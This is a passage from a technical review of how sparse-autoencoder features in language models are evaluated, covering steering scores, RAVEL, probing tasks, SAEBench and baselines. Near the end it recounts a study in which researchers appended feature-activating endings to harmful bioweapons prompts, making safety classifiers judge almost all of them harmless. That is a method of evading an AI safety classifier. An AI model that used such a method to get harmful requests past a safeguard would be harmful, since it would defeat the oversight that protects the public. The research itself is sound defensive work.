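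This formula makes it hard to score well by steering too little or too much. If steering has no effect and the model writes an excellent answer about bread, the grades are 0, 2 and 2, and the overall score is 0. If the model only repeats the word "bridge", the grades might be 2, 0 and 0, and the overall score is also 0. A reader therefore needs the three separate grades to tell a feature with no effect from one that ruins the text. A single answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, and an average of 0.6 over many answers might mean that half of them scored 1.2 and the rest scored 0.

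The choice of prompts also affects the score. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem is a poor test of a unicorn feature, because its correct answer has nothing to do with unicorns. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about a favourite colour, which a model can continue sensibly on many topics. They mainly measure how often the intended concept appears and how coherent the text remains. They also record the probability that the model gives to words related to the concept, which can reveal an effect too weak to show up in the text. They designed the prompts to make steering easy, and they describe their results as a kind of upper bound.

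A judge can also look for any effect a feature has, rather than check for a concept chosen in advance. For each feature, Danilov and colleagues generated 72 steered texts, half with the feature turned up and half with it turned down, and 36 unsteered ones. They asked the judge to find the most coherent change in behaviour and mark the texts that showed it. They divided the steered texts into six groups of 12, by type of prompt and direction of steering, and kept a feature only if at least two groups each had 10 or more texts showing the change. This procedure can reveal effects that nobody expected from the feature's label, but it relies more on the judge's interpretation.

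Both teams compared their judges with human ratings. Simpler automatic checks can miss serious damage. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran standard detectors for repeated phrases and abnormal length on their steered texts, the detectors found no failures in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

### Choosing a strength fairly

The best strength differs from feature to feature, so researchers try several and keep the one with the highest score. Reporting that same score would overstate the result on average, because luck partly determines which strength scores highest. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions for each concept and generate answers at 14 strengths. They use five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to calculate the score they report.

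Suppose that on the first five instructions a feature scores 0.3 at low strength, 0.9 at medium and 0.7 at high, so the researchers choose medium. On the other five, the scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. They report 0.6, the score at medium strength. It would be wrong to report 0.9, because they used that score to choose the strength, or to switch to 0.8 after seeing the second set. With only five instructions in each half, the result for one feature is noisy, but averaging over hundreds of concepts reduces the noise.

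### Comparing with random directions

A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. To find out whether the effect depends on the feature, researchers repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length at the same strength. If the text changes just as much and in the same way, the effect comes from the size of the push rather than the feature's direction.

When several features are steered together, the random comparison vector has to match the length of their summed vector. For example, the three Qwen features that damaged recipes together each have a decoder direction of length 1, but the sum of these directions has length 1.91, so steering all three at −500 adds a vector of length 955. The right comparison is a random direction at a strength of about 1,000, not 500. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made this comparison with 50 random directions and used an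 automatic detector to count texts that had collapsed into placeholders.

| Condition | Collapsed texts | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features at −500 | 7 of 72 | 9.7% | 4.8% to 18.7% |
| Random directions at −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 0.25% | 0.11% to 0.54% |

The intervals are far apart, so size alone can't explain the collapse. However, the random directions also reduced the texts' normal variety of words by about a third, so comparing with a random direction is not equivalent to comparing with the unsteered model.

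A control can also use other features from the same dictionary. *REINS* (2026), a study of steering a model to refuse harmful requests, sets randomly chosen features to zero, matching the number that a comparable method sets to zero. This tests whether the choice of features matters, but not whether learned directions are better than random ones, since both sets of features come from the SAE.

### Side effects in the social-bias study

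Steering with a feature may change other things even when it has the intended effect. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, October 2024) followed up the bridge demonstration with measurements. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and political views from Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model with each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20 while it answered multiple-choice questions.

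They first looked for a usable range of steering strengths. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held up between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range, which was about the same for all 29 features. There is no reason to expect the same numbers with a different model, SAE or way of scaling strength. The trade-off between steering strength and answer quality does seem general, though. Wu and colleagues later found that with every steering method they tried on Gemma-2 models, answers became less relevant to the instruction as strength rose.

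Within the usable range, many features had the expected effects. Raising the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Steering also had side effects. The same feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A feature that was active on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. But a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered several kinds of bias without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

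Durmus and colleagues concluded that the text on which a feature is active doesn't reliably predict what steering with it will do. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use features as controls, but the features themselves may not be the cause. Views on abortion and immigration are correlated in the text that models learn from, and the researchers found comparable side effects in a small experiment with written prompts. They also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, which may have changed how it understood the question. They noted that adding a constant can produce internal states too extreme for the model to handle normally.

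### RAVEL

RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), includes selectivity in its score, so an intervention should change one fact about an entity while leaving related facts alone. For example, it should make a model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. RAVEL avoids extreme values by copying a feature's value from another text, a technique called an interchange intervention.

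Karvonen and colleagues apply the test to SAEs as follows.

1. They run the model on a prompt about Paris and on another text that mentions Tokyo, and encode the activations of the two city names with the SAE.
2. They train a mask that selects which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
3. They decode the edited set of features and put the result into the model in place of the activation for Paris.
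4. They let the model complete prompts about the country of Paris and about its other attributes.

According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that reuses RAVEL, the test assumes that the model identifies the city and the question, retrieves the city's country, continent and language, and outputs whichever one the prompt asks for. The intervention should replace one of the retrieved facts.

Huang and colleagues define three scores:

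- cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to Tokyo's value
- isolation is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays correct for Paris, averaged over the other attributes
- disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

If the model answers "Japan" on 80% of the country prompts, cause is 0.80. If it still answers "French" on 90% of the language prompts and "Europe" on 50% of the continent prompts, isolation is 0.70 and disentanglement is 0.75. A disentanglement score of 0.5 is no achievement, because crude interventions can reach it. Copying nothing gives a cause of 0 and an isolation of 1, and copying everything about Tokyo would ideally give a cause of 1 and an isolation of 0.

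A perfect score may be impossible, because some facts depend on others. If steering makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model would be consistent if it also placed Paris in Asia, but that second change would lower the isolation score. Huang and colleagues accept that two attributes may be inseparable in a given model, and regard this as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge. The SAE's reconstruction error can also lower the score. Because researchers train the mask for the task, a high score shows that some set of features separates the attributes, but not that a single feature stands for "country".

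### Removing concepts from a probe

Karvonen and colleagues added two tests that set features to zero. They argue that zeroing is a stricter way than steering to test whether a small group of features captures a concept. Steering a few of the relevant features may be enough to change behaviour, but zeroing removes the concept only if the researchers have found all of them. They therefore zero sets of 5 to 500 features, and their main results use 20.

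Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Karvonen and colleagues take short biographies of professors and nurses, and train a probe for profession on a set in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The probe learns to use gender as well as profession. They then find the features that contribute most to a separate probe for gender, set them to zero, and test the first probe on a balanced set with all four combinations. The score is

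(A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before zeroing, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. Zeroing the gender features has recovered half of the possible improvement. If the features also carried information about profession, removing them would hurt the probe and lower the score.

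The test builds on SHIFT, an earlier method in which a person chose the unwanted features. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the biographies are too easy a test to validate SHIFT. Words such as "he" and "she" reveal gender, so features for individual words may be enough to remove the bias, and success on this task is weak evidence about features for abstract concepts.

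Targeted probe perturbation extends the idea to datasets with several classes and needs no artificial correlation. The researchers train one probe for each class and find the features most relevant to each. They set one class's features to zero, measure how far every probe's accuracy falls, and repeat this for the other classes. With the sign chosen so that higher is better, the score is

(average fall for the class whose features are zeroed) − (average fall for the other classes)

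If zeroing a class's features lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 0.25 on average and the accuracy of the other probes by 0.05, the score is the difference, 0.20. A probe that starts with higher accuracy can lose more of it. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a probe with an accuracy of 0.95 can lose 0.45 before it is guessing, while a probe at 0.60 can lose only 0.10. Karvonen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing these scores between different models.

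Both tests change a probe's input. They take little compute because they need only stored activations and the SAE, and never run the rest of the language model. A good score shows that a small set of features holds most of the information the probe used and little of the information for other classes, but the language model may use different information. RAVEL and scores for steered text measure changes in the model's output, so they give more direct evidence about what the features do in the model.

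## The view that the two tests together show specialised, usable features

Researchers who propose a new decomposition often run both tests on it and take good results as evidence that its features are specialised and usable. The case for this view starts with the SAE's training, which uses no labels. Suppose researchers then list some familiar concepts, such as French text or biographies of nurses, and find a single feature that detects each one. This result is expected if sparse directions correspond to meaningful properties, and it could have turned out otherwise. An ordinary probe on the whole activation provides no comparable support, because its training uses the labels to construct a direction that detects the concept.

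Probing alone can't show that a feature affects the model's output, so researchers also steer with it. Probing is still needed because a direction could push the text towards French even though the feature's activation is a poor guide to whether a text is French. When one feature does well on both tests for the same concept, luck is a poor explanation, since SAE training uses neither the labels nor the feature's effect on the output. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied comes close to doing well on both tests.

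The two tests also depend on different parts of the SAE. A probe uses activation values, which come from the encoder, while steering by addition uses only the decoder direction. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each feature kept its own encoder weights but received another feature's decoder direction.

| SAE | Probe accuracy (k = 5) | Automated interpretability | RAVEL disentanglement |
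|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |

The shuffled features are useless for steering the model, yet their scores for probing and automated interpretability barely change, because both scores depend only on when a feature is active. Only the intervention on the model's output reveals the fault, so a researcher who adds just automated interpretability to probing would still miss it.

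### How a mixture of decoders works

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, applied both tests to the mixture of decoders, a decomposition they developed. Like a transcoder, it replaces an MLP layer. A transcoder's output on each token is a weighted sum of the decoder directions of its K active features. When K is 32, the output can combine only 32 directions, although the MLP outputs of GPT-2, the smallest model in the study, have 768 dimensions. This may be why transcoders reconstruct a layer poorly when K is small.

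In a mixture of decoders, each unit is a whole matrix instead of a single direction. Oldfield and colleagues call these units experts.

1. An encoder computes a vector h of neuron values, as in the original MLP. This vector isn't sparse.
2. A separate gate gives each of the N experts a score, keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The results are the experts' activation values, a₁ to a_N.
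3. Each active expert multiplies h by its own matrix, and the layer adds up the results.

y = a₁W₁h + a₂W₂h + … + a_N W_N h

Storing a separate matrix for every expert is impractical. With about 86,000 experts, a single layer of Llama-3.2-3B would need 2.16 trillion parameters. The experts therefore share one matrix D, and expert n has only a vector cₙ, which rescales the output of D entry by entry:

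Wₙh = cₙ ∗ (Dh)

This reduces the layer to 604 million parameters. Oldfield and colleagues prove that if cₙ has no zero entries, Wₙ has the same rank as D. One expert's output can then vary in as many independent directions as the output of D.

For example, let Dh = (2, −1), c₁ = (1, 1) and c₂ = (0.5, −2), with activation values a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.4. Expert 1 contributes (2, −1) and Expert 2 contributes 0.4 × (1, 2) = (0.4, 0.8), so the layer's output is (2.4, −0.2).

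To steer with an expert, researchers add more of its output:

y′ = y + λWₙh

Here λ is the steering strength. In the example, steering with expert 2 adds λ × (1, 2). On another token, where Dh might be (−1, 3), it adds λ × (−0.5, −6), which points in a quite different direction. An expert therefore has no single decoder direction, and its effect depends more on context than that of a transcoder feature, which adds the same vector, λdₙ, on every token.

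Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers for four models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, comparing their design, the mixture of decoders, with two kinds of transcoder. Their design preserved the model's next-token predictions better at every K they tried, and at the smallest K its reconstruction error was as little as a tenth of a transcoder's. When two of the models continued 512 snippets of text using the new layers, their continuations also matched the original model's more often. But an accurate replacement is of little use for interpretability if each expert responds to unrelated things, so they used probing and steering to check whether the gain in accuracy had made the experts less specialised.

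### Probing and steering the experts

The probing tasks came from SAEBench and from Gurnee and colleagues. Twenty-four tasks used whole passages and covered four news topics, five programming languages, five European languages, eight professions, and positive and negative product reviews. Another ten used the surnames of well-known people to test for six occupations, two genders and whether they were alive or dead. For each task, the researchers took the 100 units with the largest difference in means, fitted a separate probe to each one, and reported the best F1 on held-out text. Like Gao and colleagues, they used each unit's score before the sparsity step.

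On the news topics, the best experts did about as well as the best transcoder features and better than the features of TopK SAEs. They also did comparably well on the other 20 passage tasks, but were slightly worse on average on the surnames. The researchers also tested two-word phrases and found no feature that predicted them in any of the layers they trained. Every result is slightly too high because the researchers chose the best of 100 units on the same held-out text they used for the final score. The error should be small for the passage datasets, which each have at least 2,000 test passages, and it applies to all the layer types alike.

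The steering test used the first 100 units of each layer by index number, each at a strength of 100. For each unit, the model continued the prompt "Let's talk about" ten times, for 32 tokens each time. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, then gave each set of ten texts two grades from 0 to 1, one for how clearly the texts shared a concept, theme, style or structure, and one for grammatical fluency. The mixture of decoders again did about as well as the alternatives, with a similar trade-off between the two grades.

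Taking units in index order is an advantage of this experiment, because these 100 weren't picked for being easy to interpret, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge feature was. But the fixed steering strength makes the comparison between layer types less exact. An expert's push depends on h and a transcoder feature's doesn't, so a strength of 100 may not be an equally large push in both.

A more important limitation is that the judges looked for any shared theme, not for a concept that a probe had found. Ten texts that all turned to cookery would get a high grade even if the expert was normally active on legal documents. Ten texts that broke down in the same way could also score well for shared structure, though they would lose marks for fluency. The steered experts were also mostly different from those that did best in probing. The 34 probing tasks can pick out at most 34 of the 21,490 experts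 in the GPT-2 layer. If those 34 were spread evenly across the layer, the chance that any of them was among the first 100 would be about 15%.

The probing and steering results don't connect what an expert detects with what it does, and the combined argument gets its strength from that connection. Chanin's shuffling experiment suggests a way to see this gap. If someone shuffled the vectors cₙ among the experts, the probing scores would be exactly the same, because probes use only the gate. If the researchers added the steering push to the original layer's output, the average steering grades should hardly change either, because the same effects would still be there under different index numbers. Poor reconstruction would reveal the mismatch, and these layers reconstruct well, so there is no reason to suspect one in them.

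Oldfield and colleagues claim less than the strongest version of the view. They set out to show only that the features contribute to the model's output in a predictable way, not that their experts are among the best tools for controlling it. They acknowledge that nobody knows which concepts an unsupervised method ought to learn, and expect only that a useful method will learn "at least a handful" of common concepts. They conclude that the experts are about as specialised as the features of existing methods, and the evidence supports that comparison reasonably well.

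### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and target L0 values from 20 to 640. They trained all the SAEs for a given layer on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score should come from the SAEs themselves.

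They evaluated these SAEs with eight metrics, in four groups:

- **reconstruction**, measured by loss recovered
- **interpretability**, measured by automated interpretability
- **concept detection**, measured by sparse probing and feature absorption
- **disentanglement**, measured by RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and unlearning

Absorption occurs when a feature for a general concept, such as words beginning with S, does not activate on some words because a more specific feature activates instead. The unlearning metric uses steering to remove knowledge. The researchers pick 10 or 20 features that activate on text about dangerous biology but rarely on ordinary text, and clamp them to a negative value whenever they activate. They count only settings that keep accuracy at 99% or higher on unrelated questions the model could already answer, and record how far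 accuracy on the biology questions falls.

In the single-feature probing test, every SAE clearly beat the best single coordinate of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which scored 0.65 in accuracy. A 16,000-feature SAE for the same layer scored 0.756 when Chanin reran the test. This is evidence that SAE features match familiar concepts better than the model's own coordinates do. But those coordinates have no special meaning under the superposition hypothesis, so they are a weak baseline. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, gives a stronger one. The SAEs' advantage over it was much larger at k = 5 than at k = 1.

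The SAEs' single-feature scores fell within a narrow range across designs, widths and L0 values, and differed much less from one another than from the scores of the raw coordinates. At the largest width, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored best, so choosing a design by single-feature probing alone would have favoured ReLU, which did worse than the other designs on five of the eight metrics, including loss recovered.

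The Matryoshka SAE performed best overall. Its training requires a small first group of features to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This pushes the early features towards general concepts and leaves the details to later ones. On Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs were best on absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. Their reconstruction was slightly worse than that of several other designs. Their lead was largest at the greatest width and often disappeared above an L0 of 200. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, they had no advantage on spurious correlation removal.

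Karvonen and colleagues found no width or L0 that was best on every metric. Wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and their features were easier to describe. For most designs, wider dictionaries also scored worse on absorption and spurious correlation, which the researchers attribute to concepts being split into narrower ones. A lower L0 often helped automated interpretability, while a higher one improved reconstruction, RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. The researchers suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They don't combine the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

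One of their controls supports the view more directly. They trained some SAEs on the activations of Pythia-1B and others on a copy of the model with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model scored much higher on sparse probing, while those for the random model did about as well as raw residual stream values, or worse. High probing scores therefore depend on something the language model learned, not just on training an SAE. But an ordinary probe's accuracy also fell, from 94% on the trained model to 84% on the random one, so part of the difference comes from how much information the activations contain. The SAEs in this control are also fully trained, unlike a frozen dictionary, which keeps some of the SAE's parts at or near random values.

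### Scores as proof of quality

Developers of new decompositions now use these benchmarks to show that their methods are better. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, present BeFOND, a decomposition with no encoder. A standard SAE computes each feature's score in one step. BeFOND updates its estimates repeatedly, and a feature's estimate falls when another feature with an overlapping direction already accounts for the same part of the activation. To assess it, they chose single-feature probing on 113 tasks and RAVEL, which they describe as testing "two complementary capabilities". These were the results at a width of about 524,000 on Gemma-2-2B:

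| Decomposition | Training tokens | Single-feature accuracy | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 50 million | 0.774 | – |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50 million | – | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope SAE | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that lets the number of active features vary by token. It performed best on RAVEL among standard SAEs with the same training budget.

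BeFOND leads by at least 0.015 on probing and 0.07 on RAVEL, and Chanin estimates that a difference of 0.004 between two single runs is already unlikely to be noise on either test. At k = 5, the differences in accuracy were smaller, and the methods' ranking by F1 and AUC changed with width.

Vafaii and colleagues also report that BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope SAE's probing score after about 6 million tokens, over 1,000 times fewer than the SAE used. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because probing scores can level off very early in training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE design had a single-feature accuracy of 0.708 with a training budget of 5 million and 0.709 with 50 million. Over the same range, its automated interpretability score rose from 0.692 to 0.736. Two SAEs with equal probing scores can therefore differ in other important ways.

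SAEs also need to be compared at matched sparsity. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a design that matches or improves on earlier SAEs on several SAEBench metrics, particularly absorption and RAVEL. The design reuses a core of features from earlier SAEs, and in the main version the sparsity limit doesn't apply to this core. The true L0 is therefore higher than the nominal one, which matters because RAVEL scores tend to improve with L0. To address this, the researchers trained a second version with the limit on all features and found similar overall trends.

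### Ranking two dictionaries and certifying one

All these results are rankings. Researchers can rank two dictionaries even with a flawed test if its flaws affect both about equally. For example, if the labels are wrong on 10% of passages, both scores will usually fall, but the better dictionary will usually still score higher. To show that a single dictionary has found specialised, usable features, researchers also need to know how much of it the test covers and what score a bad dictionary would get.

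There is fairly good evidence that sparse probing can rank dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* shows that Matryoshka SAEs also lead on artificial data, both in probing and in recovering the known features, again despite poor reconstruction. Chanin compared probe accuracy on such data with how closely each SAE's decoder directions matched the true ones. For concepts that corresponded to one feature within the SAE's capacity, the rank correlation at k = 1 was 0.70, where 1 means identical rankings. For features too rare for an SAE of that width to be expected to learn, it was 0.01. This difference is expected, because accuracy on features that an SAE has not learned should be a poor measure of its quality.

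Two of the disentanglement metrics did much worse in the same audit. Spurious correlation removal scored a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At its usual setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well SAEs matched the true directions, and on Gemma-2-2B its scores fell during training when the test zeroed 50 or more features. Chanin recommends using neither. Dropping them removes part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, but their lead on RAVEL and absorption remains. The metrics also agreed less on similar SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a set of very different ones. For small design changes, the SAE that ranks first therefore depends largely on the choice of metric.

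Validating a whole dictionary is harder. In the artificial data, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy at k = 16, but the average similarity between its directions and the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. An SAE could therefore get a nearly perfect probing score with mediocre recovery of the features. On Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE in the shuffling experiment scored 0.858, while an SAE with random weights and the same L0 still scored 0.744. RAVEL has a wider useful range, from about 0.29 for the shuffled or random SAE to 0.87 for a method that Karvonen and colleagues trained directly on the task.

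Another problem is that sparse probing examines few of a dictionary's features. SAEBench has 35 probing tasks, so at k = 1 it examines at most 35 features of a dictionary with about 65,000, or roughly 0.05%. A good average shows that the dictionary contains some features that detect familiar concepts. It gives little information about the rest, which a researcher would need to trust when looking for something unexpected.

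Two dictionaries can also do equally well with different features. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained the same SAE design on the same data from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the features recurred. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the same point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". If both dictionaries score well, their scores can't show that either one contains the model's own units of computation. Someone who only wants to detect French, or to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the city's language, may not need that evidence, since either dictionary could be usable.

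## The view that learned features must beat simpler methods

Detecting French or changing what a model writes does not require an SAE. An ordinary probe on the raw activations can detect French, and a user can prompt the model to write in French. Some researchers therefore argue that good probing and steering scores mean little until they are compared with a baseline, a simpler method given the same task.

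There is no ground truth for checking learned features, and reconstruction scores are a weak substitute. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs help people understand language models, they should also improve performance on a real task that is hard to fake. Beating a strong baseline would be good evidence for the features, because we would not expect an arbitrary way of splitting up activations to do so.

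Features can also be expected to help with probing in particular, because they let a probe fit fewer coefficients. An ordinary probe on Gemma-2-9B fits about 3,500, one for each number in the activation. With only 20 labelled passages, a vast number of settings separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, and many of them rely on accidents of those passages. A k-sparse probe can use only a few features. If one of them responds to French and the others to unrelated things, a k-sparse probe for French is much less likely to rely on such accidents. Features should therefore help most when training data is scarce or misleading, since an ordinary probe can find a good direction without them when it has plenty of clean data.

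### The 113 probing tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this prediction on 113 yes-or-no datasets. Some tasks were simple, such as detecting a particular phrase. They expected others to be hard, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

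They gave five baseline methods the activation of each passage's last token:

- Logistic regression on the whole activation is the ordinary probe.
- PCA regression fits a logistic regression to the activation's principal components.
- K-nearest neighbours looks up the training passages with the most similar activations and goes by their labels.
- XGBoost adds up the results of many small decision trees.
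- A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network, here with one to three hidden layers.

The SAE probes also used the last token. The researchers ranked features by difference in means, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. These probes are much less restricted than a single-feature probe, so they give the SAE a better chance against the baselines.

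With so many tasks and methods, an SAE probe is bound to score best on some task by luck. The researchers therefore asked whether adding SAE probes to the five baselines would improve a person's results. They call this procedure a "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow.

1. Train all the baselines and measure their AUC on validation passages, which are separate from the training passages.
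2. Choose the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on a third set, the test passages.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates and choose again by validation AUC.
4. Subtract the test AUC in step 2 from the test AUC of the new choice.

Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation passages and 0.89 on the test passages, while an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.87. If we choose the method with the higher validation AUC, adding the SAE probe as an option lowers the test AUC by 0.02. If the SAE probe had scored 0.85 in validation, we would still have chosen logistic regression, and the test AUC would not have changed. Adding an SAE probe therefore lowers the test result only if the probe does better than logistic regression in validation and worse in the test.

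The researchers began with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training passages. They chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. They acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once makes a lucky validation score more likely. But the best SAE probe also did worse than the baseline on average when they skipped the selection step and compared the two directly.

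### Four harder conditions

This result did not surprise the researchers, because features add little when data is plentiful and clean. They then tested four conditions in which they expected an ordinary probe to struggle.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Used 2 to 1,024 training passages | Quiver of arrows |
| Unbalanced classes | Made 5% to 95% of the passages positive | Quiver of arrows |
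| Wrong labels | Flipped up to half of the training labels | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| New kinds of text | Tested on altered text, such as translations, for eight tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

The last two conditions need a direct comparison because performance on the validation passages no longer predicts test performance well. In the condition with wrong labels, for example, the validation labels are wrong too.

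SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions, even though the researchers chose them on as many as 40 datasets in some settings. On new kinds of text, they often did worse than logistic regression.

The "living room" feature, which did much worse on French sentences than on English ones, illustrates one cause. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation. A probe that depends on this feature can't do well on French, however carefully someone trains it.

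Another possible cause is that the probes used irrelevant features that happened to differ between the classes in training. To check, the researchers took three tasks with poor results and had one language model describe the top eight features and another rank them by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on new text by 0.024 and 0.052. The third task needed all eight features. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by the new text, so the larger problem seems to be that the relevant features were too narrow.

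The researchers compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found little sign that better SAEs might improve the results. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The researchers ran the study's main experiments at layer 20 because the baselines did best there, but they also gave the SAEs an advantage by using test scores to decide which SAEs to include. Later studies, such as *Beyond SAEs* (2026), use the 113 tasks to compare decompositions with one another, which doesn't settle whether any of them is better than an ordinary probe.

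### Earlier positive results

Kantamneni and colleagues were partly responding to more favourable reports. In October 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, described preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained one classifier on raw activations and another on SAE features, using each feature's maximum value over all the tokens in the prompt. The feature classifier did about as well as the raw-activation classifier, or slightly better, on prompts written by a language model, but raw activations from the last token did better on prompts written by people.

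Features had their largest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or into encodings such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters and digits. The feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This is the opposite of the "living room" result, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The classifier could combine many features, and the researchers had trained its SAE on a large amount of extra biology text. They called raw activations "a strong baseline" and noted that features add considerable complexity.

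Kantamneni and colleagues object that the bioweapons study used a single classification task, and that its pooled baseline was weak because it took the maximum of each number in the activation separately across tokens. A feature's maximum is easy to interpret as the strongest sign of a concept anywhere in the prompt, but a single number in the residual stream usually has no such meaning. Taking each maximum separately also combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed.

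They built a better baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns which tokens to use as well as what to look for. It has two vectors, q and v. For the activation xₜ of each token t, it computes a weight αₜ and then a weighted average:

αₜ = e^(xₜ·q) / (e^(x₁·q) + … + e^(xₙ·q))

score = α₁(x₁·v) + … + αₙ(xₙ·v)

The weights always add up to 1. Suppose a passage has three tokens, their products with q are 0, 3 and 0, and their products with v are −1, 4 and −1. The weights are about 0.045, 0.91 and 0.045, so the score is about 3.5. A probe that used only the last token would give a score of −1 and leave out the evidence in the middle token.

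When all the probes used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used the maximum over all tokens while the baselines still used only the last. When the researchers added attention-pooled probes and let both sides choose between one token and the whole passage, the figure fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage of features had come from access to more of the text. But 8.7% is still above 2.2%, so SAE probes may be the better choice for a few tasks.

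A similar issue affects the results of Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested SAE features on safety tasks such as detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training and toxic text in five languages. They summed each feature's values over the passage, set the result to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to the whole dictionary. These classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8, averaged over the classes, and outperformed both word counts and a probe on raw activations. But the raw-activation probe used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used every token. The SAE classifier also had at least 16,000 features to use, so its success doesn't show that one or a few of them capture toxicity.

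Kantamneni and colleagues tried converting features to ones and zeros in the same way and found no significant benefit. Lamsiyah and colleagues compared the two studies and agree that the choice of baseline matters. They caution that it may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also used different data, classifiers and ways of selecting features.

Kantamneni and Engels were themselves optimistic at first. In an early forum post on the same project, they reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across about 60 datasets and various amounts of training data, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training passages. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition. The advantage disappeared once they had to choose between methods by validation scores, because they couldn't reliably tell in advance when the SAE probe would be better.

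Both teams also used features to find faults in datasets, but the baselines came closer to matching them than the researchers had expected. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary probe for ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation, which points to the same accidental full stops as the SAE feature. An ordinary probe also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset. Features still had a practical advantage because public websites already provide descriptions of them. They can also separate several faults in one dataset, whereas an ordinary probe combines them into one direction.

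In the bioweapons study by Bricken and colleagues, one feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, which usually came with harmless requests in the training data. The researchers wrote three endings that activated this feature and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the classifier that used features and the one that didn't then judged almost all of the prompts harmless. Endings based on the raw activations were far less effective, but the researchers found them by looking at individual numbers in the activation, which is again a weak baseline. They could instead have searched for text that strongly activates the whole direction learned by the probe.

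### Google DeepMind's study of harmful intent

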